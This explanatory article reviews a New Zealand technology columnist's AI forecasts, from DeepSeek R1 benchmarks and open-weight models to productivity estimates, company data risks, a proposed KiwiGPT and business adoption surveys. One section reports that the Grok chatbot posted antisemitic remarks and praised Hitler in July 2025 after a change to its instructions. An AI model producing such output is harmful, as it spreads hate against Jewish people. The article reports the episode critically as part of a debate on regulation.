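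The "50 times" figure probably came from DeepSeek's advertising, which said R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task. Prices also reflect the seller's profit margin, so this comparison can't show how much less computing R1 needed.

On performance, DeepSeek's own results show a near tie with o1:

| Test | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
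| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |

R1 comfortably beat Meta's models, so Griffin was right about one of the two American companies he named. OpenAI had already announced o3, which was stronger than o1, though the public could not yet use it.

Investors reacted as if the low-cost account of DeepSeek were true. Bennett reported that Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of about a trillion New Zealand dollars. Griffin judged the longer-term effect better than the market did. He wrote that the American companies would stay dominant, copy what DeepSeek had learned and advance the field again. He also doubted that cheaper models would weaken the technology giants, and cited the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who calls their users "cloud serfs" because they produce valuable content without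 pay.

His best forecast in the column was that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would "flood the market". By August 2025 the analyst Benedict Evans was describing a wave of best-in-class Chinese open-weight models. That wave had helped push OpenAI into releasing its first open models since 2019. Open-weight models have stayed close behind closed ones. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

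"Anyone can download the software and run the model" needs a qualification. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, is a 690-gigabyte download, according to Willison, and needs a server with several expensive chips. Most people who use a model this large rent it from a company with the hardware. Smaller models can run at home, and by November 2026 Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter Chinese model on his laptop.

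Griffin also hoped that competition might bring the price of a powerful assistant down from $25–$38 a month to $10. In January 2026, OpenAI began selling a cheaper US$8-a-month plan worldwide, but it has tighter limits than Plus. AI companies have mostly used cheaper computing to offer better models at the old price.

### Grok and the case for legislation

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. Griffin called this a warning about building "edgy" AI without ethical brakes, and wanted guardrails "backed by legislation that actually works". He discussed the same subject on the radio that week, in RNZ's *New technology* (2025). His position had hardly changed since 2023, although his 2024 feature quoted Frith Tweedie, a privacy consultant who wanted to test existing law before "racing off to legislate".

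He doesn't say what the legislation should require, which matters in the Grok case because Musk's company xAI blamed a change to the software and instructions surrounding the model, not the model itself. Legally required testing of each new model before release would not have caught the fault. The law would have to cover changes to a product already in use, which chatbot companies make all the time.

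### GPT-5 and after

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The ITP Techblog summary of Griffin's round-up that week says that it "finally drops" and gives no verdict on the model. The word "finally" was fair, since *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* traces the delays back to December 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity.

For a few weeks, a plateau in AI progress seemed more plausible than it had in January. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 16% for xAI's Grok 4. An article in The Conversation (2025) suggested that GPT-5's release might mark a shift away from ever more complicated models. Understanding AI reported no big jump in the previous six months and suggested that the reasoning method might also be reaching its limits. It added that OpenAI's choice of name had caused part of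 the disappointment, because o1 was the real leap and deserved to be called GPT-5.

The pause had ended by November, when Griffin discussed a revival of Google's AI ambitions in RNZ's *Chip war, AI recipe slop, 2025 local tech highlights* (2025), less than a year after Pichai's remarks about the hill.

AI models kept improving afterward on two measures from the research group Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single scale, and the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, above that trend. Epoch also runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

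The new training method works especially well in mathematics, where software can check the answers, and progress has been less even in work that needs judgement. But the index covers much more than mathematics, and it shows no plateau in the two years around the Listener's column.

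## What has he said about New Zealand businesses and AI?

Since 2024 Griffin has argued that New Zealand firms are slow to adopt AI and that the government does too little to help. He is also impatient with technology companies that promise the country huge gains if it buys more of their software. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that his criticism of slow adoption now applies more to how deeply firms use AI than to how many use it.

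### The case for hurrying up

In his February 2024 feature for the NZ Herald, Griffin argued that AI might help raise New Zealand's productivity, but that local businesses had been slower than those in other countries to invest in it. New Zealand's output per hour worked was well behind that of Denmark and Ireland in the 2022 rankings of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Matt Ensor, founder of the Auckland start-up FranklyAI, told Griffin that companies didn't understand the technology, how to use it responsibly or what it could add.

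Griffin also blamed the government. Australia had a national plan and a National Artificial Intelligence Centre to speed up AI adoption, while New Zealand had neither and was closing the Productivity Commission, which looked for ways to raise productivity. He conceded that AI alone was "no silver bullet".

He gave no figures for uptake, and Ensor sells AI to businesses. For small firms, though, the comparison was probably right at the time. The law firm Duncan Cotterill's *New Zealand releases its first AI strategy* cites research that found 68% of small and medium-sized New Zealand businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, against 38% in Australia. In 2024, 67% of larger New Zealand businesses already used AI.

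Frith Tweedie, the privacy consultant, was as wary of rushing into AI as of rushing into new laws. Chatbots made up facts and repeated biases, and firms that ignored this could harm their customers and staff, and then their own reputations. Tweedie wanted businesses to assess a system's impact before using it and to scrutinise suppliers whose products they didn't fully understand. This is compatible with Ensor's complaint, since a company that doesn't understand AI is likely to adopt it late and use it badly.

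Ensor had a different warning for companies that build AI products. Each time OpenAI or a similar company updates its model, he said, it "wipes out 10,000 start-ups". His number is rhetorical, but these updates do threaten smaller companies. Griffin compared the threat to what happened to torch apps in 2013, when they lost their market because Apple built a torch into the iPhone's software. OpenAI has since added meeting notes and slides to ChatGPT, which now competes with two of the five apps Griffin recommended in 2023.

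### How large are the gains?

Griffin's 2024 feature contains two forecasts. By his account, the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth over a decade, while the consulting firm McKinsey expected generative AI to enable growth of 0.1% to 0.6% a year until 2040. Suppose a worker produces $100 an hour and nothing else changes. After ten years of extra growth at a rate *r*, the worker produces 100 × (1 + *r*)^10 dollars an hour:

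| Extra growth each year | Output per hour after ten years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (McKinsey, low) | $101.00 | about 1% |
| 0.6% (McKinsey, high) | $106.16 | about 6% |
| 1.5% (Goldman Sachs) | $116.05 | about 16% |

The highest forecast is about 16 times the lowest, a gap that Griffin doesn't mention. At McKinsey's low end, a country that ignored AI for ten years would miss only a small gain. According to the passage he quotes, the gain depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology and what workers do with the time it frees, which explains much of the uncertainty.

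By August 2024, Griffin was complaining in *BYO AI won't cut it, tech tycoon's horror holiday* about yet another "tech vendor-sponsored report". The consulting firm Accenture, which produced the report for Microsoft, suggested that generative AI could save each worker who used it an average of 275 hours a year and add $76 billion to the economy by 2038. That is about six hours a week over 46 working weeks.

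Griffin, a journalist who tries out AI tools as part of his job, estimated that he saved 20 to 30 minutes a day, mostly by using Perplexity and similar tools for research. That is between 77 and 115 hours a year, well under half of Accenture's average. His figure was only a guess, and Accenture was forecasting what widespread use might bring. But he had reason for doubt, because AI didn't yet do a good job of managing his inbox, calendar, invoicing and accounts, the tasks where it would have saved him the most time. Gemini summarised his email threads reasonably well but wrote clunky replies. Users of Microsoft's Copilot gave him widely varying accounts of whether it helped.

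Griffin accepted Accenture's view that New Zealand was in a "BYO AI" phase, in which workers bring their own tools, and that the large gains would come when organisations invested in their own systems. This is the most convenient conclusion for Microsoft, which sells such systems. Griffin wanted research on where AI was already saving time.

The $76 billion figure reappeared in the government's AI strategy of July 2025, and Duncan Cotterill gives its source as Microsoft. Griffin repeated the number that week with a sceptical "supposedly", but didn't tell readers that it was the Microsoft estimate he had questioned 11 months earlier.

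Some later studies do cover results. In *New Zealand's AI Productivity Report* (2025), from the AI Forum, an industry body, 91% of businesses reported efficiency gains. Griffin's podcast sponsor, 2degrees, published *AI moves from hype to hard results for Kiwi businesses* in 2026. In it, Deloitte Access Economics calculated that the average small or medium-sized business using AI earned about $400,000 more in a year than a comparable one that didn't. AI didn't necessarily cause the difference, because even among similar firms, the better-run ones may be more likely to buy it. Hines (2026), in *AI productivity gains reshape workforce planning for NZ businesses*, reports a more modest result from the official Survey of Business Operations, in which almost 60% of firms using AI said it had raised worker productivity. That figure doesn't show how much any of them gained.

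### Company data

In his October 2023 column on work tools, Griffin warned that pasting company information into ChatGPT "will feed that information back into the model" and might expose it to other users. This is too definite. Chatting with a model doesn't change its parameters, so the text can't reach other users straight away. OpenAI could keep the conversation and train a later model on it, unless the user had opted out, which had been possible since April 2023. Even if the text is never used for training, storing a confidential document on another company's servers is a risk.

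His example is Samsung, which he says discovered the problem "to its embarrassment". He doesn't say what its staff pasted into ChatGPT or name anyone who received it from the chatbot. His account illustrates careless handling of company data, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT passed one user's secrets to another.

Griffin gives businesses sound practical advice. He tells them to find out where their data goes, how the supplier uses it and who can see it, and reminds them that the Privacy Act requires them to protect information about individuals. He recommends connecting to OpenAI's models through its programming interface or Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which he says lets data "stay private". In practice this means OpenAI does not train on the data by default. The data still goes to an outside supplier, so the business has to read the contract. The Act covers only personal information,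 so protecting trade secrets is up to the company.

Many people still need the advice. In a survey by the security company Avast, 21% of New Zealand adults had shared a work document with an AI tool or considered doing so, according to RNZ's *The 'AI confidence trap' many New Zealanders are caught in* (2026). The Employers and Manufacturers Association (EMA) has clearer evidence from its own members. Of more than 300 firms, 83% used AI but only 13% had a policy on it, according to EMA's *AI Adoption Surges Among SMEs, but Businesses Risk Falling Behind* (2026).

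### KiwiGPT

Griffin made his most ambitious proposal in June 2023, when he asked whether New Zealand could build its own AI model, a KiwiGPT. Britain had just committed £900 million to a supercomputer, partly to develop its own models, nicknamed BritGPT. Griffin was about to cancel ChatGPT Plus because of its price, and he feared an "AI divide" between those who could afford the better tools and those who could not. He quoted a United Nations agency's warning that subscription prices would be a higher barrier in poorer countries.

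He thought building a copy of ChatGPT would cost too much. Instead, he suggested a local chatbot that would give extra weight to trusted New Zealand sources and use a licensed model, such as OpenAI's, for the rest. Iwi (Māori tribes) could work together on a model that reflected Māori culture and knowledge. He also suggested that the government negotiate free access to commercial AI for schools and community groups, much as non-profits get free or discounted software.

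The local sources would be easy to add because the chatbot could consult them without further training, as NotebookLM does with a user's documents. This would help with facts, such as a council's rules, but would do less for te reo Māori, the Māori language, because fluency depends on the model's parameters. Improving fluency would take further training on Māori text, and iwi would have to decide whether to supply that text and on what terms. AI tools in government were still "stumbling over" te reo and Māori legal concepts in April 2026, according to the BusinessDesk notes for Griffin's podcast.

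Griffin doesn't estimate what any of this would cost. He says many local organisations had already developed large language models, but names none. FranklyAI, the local company he profiled the next year, brokers other companies' models. Licence fees usually rise with use, so a free national chatbot would cost more as more people used it.

Control is a harder problem. He admired the British plan because it reduced dependence on "profit-driven Big Tech companies", but one of those companies would set the price of a licensed KiwiGPT and control much of its behaviour. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's would now reduce that dependence, though someone would still have to pay for the computers. The government has no plans to go further. According to *Govt's 'light touch' AI strategy aims to boost private investment* (Mace, 2025), its 2025 strategy treats developing models in New Zealand as unrealistic.

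### The "nothing burger"

New Zealand was the last OECD country to publish an AI strategy, as RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025) noted. In that week's round-up, Griffin agreed "entirely" with Collin Bjork of Massey University, who had called the strategy a "nothing burger" because ministers promised so little new policy or investment. Griffin found almost nothing in it on retraining workers or preparing for AI agents to take over white-collar work. He wanted the government to coordinate and fund a push with targets and milestones, and again cited Australia's national centre as the example.

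He also thought light regulation at home might hinder companies exporting to the European Union and Australia, which had or would soon have dedicated AI laws. This is debatable, because an exporter has to meet European rules whatever New Zealand's law requires. Australia decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on its existing laws.

Ministers had a case for doing little. McBeth (2025) reported in *New AI strategy highlights potential for healthcare* that Shane Reti, the minister responsible, agreed that the country was falling behind other small advanced economies. But Reti saw uncertainty as a main obstacle. In his foreword, published by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), he offered to remove unintended legal barriers and give clear guidance within existing law, and told companies to "invest with confidence". Simon Bridges, chief executive of the Auckland Business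 Chamber, welcomed this, saying the strategy "clears up uncertainty", according to Scoop's *New AI Strategy A Confidence Boost For Kiwi Business*.

The ministry's research partly supports each side. Its survey of 500 small and medium-sized businesses in April 2025 found that 94% knew of at least one AI tool. Some were being slowed down by a lack of knowledge, not knowing where to start and worries about risk, according to MBIE's *AI adoption by New Zealand small and medium-sized businesses* (2025). Guidance might ease worries about risk, but firms that lack knowledge need the training Griffin asked for.

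In a larger survey late that year, about half of the owners and managers who used AI or were interested in it wanted short courses or expert advice. Only 19% of this group would turn to the government to learn about such technology, while 78% would use the internet, according to MBIE's *Business Digital Capability* (2026). Official guidance may therefore go unread, and a national centre would first have to attract an audience. The ministry has since begun a pilot that connects eligible small businesses with AI experts, a modest version of what Griffin wanted.

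### An airline and an hour a week

Air New Zealand was already making the kind of company-wide investment that Griffin had called for in 2024. In a July 2025 round-up, he covered the airline's partnership with OpenAI, which the ITP Techblog summary describes as "a productivity push". The airline gave ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, to all 3,500 of its corporate staff and planned to test new products with AI before showing them to human focus groups, according to BusinessDesk's *Air NZ inks direct partnership with ChatGPT maker OpenAI*.

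Nikhil Ravishankar, then Air New Zealand's chief digital officer, said the airline already had about 1,500 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. He called them "rudimentary agents" in the Otago Daily Times article *Air NZ sees AI use as 'force for good'*. The airline had almost one for every two corporate employees, but the number of bots doesn't measure hours saved or delays avoided. Few local firms could strike a similar deal. BusinessDesk attributed Air New Zealand's deal partly to personal contacts between senior people at the two companies.

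For small businesses, Griffin passed on advice from J.D. Trask, the podcast guest who compared agents to Lego: find one monotonous task that takes at least an hour each week or month and try to automate it. Griffin called the advice useful, and it at least lets an owner measure the result. Saving an hour a week adds up to about 46 hours a year, so a worker would need to automate six such tasks to reach Accenture's 275 hours. Saving an hour a month adds up to only 12, and setting up the agent and checking its work could easily take that long.

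### Jobs

In his 2024 feature, Griffin cited unnamed experts who thought AI would probably replace up to 40% of workers' functions. That would not necessarily eliminate 40% of jobs. If software took over 40% of the work in a five-person office, the employer could keep three people, or keep all five and get more done.

So far, employers mostly report the second outcome or little change. Hines reported that almost 90% of AI-using firms in the official survey said their overall employment had stayed the same. The survey can't count people whom firms would have hired without AI, and it covers the period before agents became widespread in small companies. Griffin is looking ahead when he complains that the government has no plan for displaced workers.

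In June 2026, an episode of Griffin's podcast covered the government's plan to cut 8,700 public sector jobs and save $2.4 billion. According to the BusinessDesk episode notes, the guest, Brandon Hutcheson, whose employer, HSO, sells IT services, argued that the cuts could prompt a redesign of government around AI. Hutcheson wanted agencies to sort their work by how much of it software could do, and to keep some functions for humans only. He also criticised the government for telling public servants that their jobs were at risk while expecting them to lead the automation.

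An episode that April had given reasons for caution. Cécile Meier, a BusinessDesk journalist, had used official information requests to investigate AI in government. She found that police had used AI to cut the time spent on each minor crime file from between eight and ten minutes to as little as one to three, saving an estimated 18,000 hours a year. That is the work of about ten full-time employees, so AI would need hundreds of similar successes to make up fully for a cut of 8,700 jobs. Meier also found that agencies measured their own time savings, often with help from the companies selling the tools, and paid little attention to errors. Griffin had made much the same complaint about the Accenture report.

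### How many firms use AI now?

Individuals took up AI faster than their employers did. One NZ's *The Trust Imperative* (2026) reported that three in four New Zealanders had interacted with an AI tool or service in the past year, though this would include customers who encountered a company's chatbot. In August 2024 Griffin repeated a claim that 84% of New Zealand's knowledge workers used generative AI, among the highest rates in the world. Six months earlier he had called the country's businesses laggards. Both could be true if staff were using their own tools while their employers had adopted nothing.

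The best count of firms using AI comes from the Survey of Business Operations, which found that 52% used it and another 18% planned to. Selected businesses were legally required to respond, according to Scoop's *Business AI Use Covered By New National Survey* (2026). Even so, just under 10,000 took part, although officials had planned to survey around 20,000.

Private surveys give a wider range of answers, mostly because they cover different kinds of firms. The lender Prospa commissioned a survey of small businesses (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand small businesses adopt AI as hold-outs shrink*). Amazon's cloud division published another survey (Sugue, 2026, *New Zealand firms split on AI as strategy gap widens*). The technology company Datacom surveyed larger organisations (Lagonsin, 2026, *New Zealand firms struggle to scale AI across business*).

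| Survey | Reported by | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Digital Capability, late 2025 | MBIE | 2,508 owners and senior managers | About half |
| Business Operations, mid-2026 | Hines | Nearly 10,000 firms with six or more staff | 52% |
| EMA, July 2026 | EMA | More than 300 member firms | 83% |
| Datacom, September 2026 | Lagonsin | 207 leaders of larger organisations | 91% |
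| Amazon, September 2026 | Sugue | 1,000 businesses | Half, "consistently" |
| Prospa, October 2026 | Mitchell | 501 firms with fewer than 50 full-time staff | 59% |

None of this suggests that New Zealand is still far behind. In Britain, about 35% of firms with ten or more employees use AI, according to the Office for National Statistics. The two countries define AI use differently and survey different sizes of firm, so the figures don't prove that New Zealand is ahead.

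Few firms have gone far with AI, however. Only 7% of the small businesses in Prospa's survey said AI was strategically important and part of several functions, and 15% of those in Amazon's had a formal AI strategy. In Datacom's surveys of larger organisations, AI use rose from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2026, but the share reporting that AI had transformed their core operations fell from 8% to 4% in the last year.
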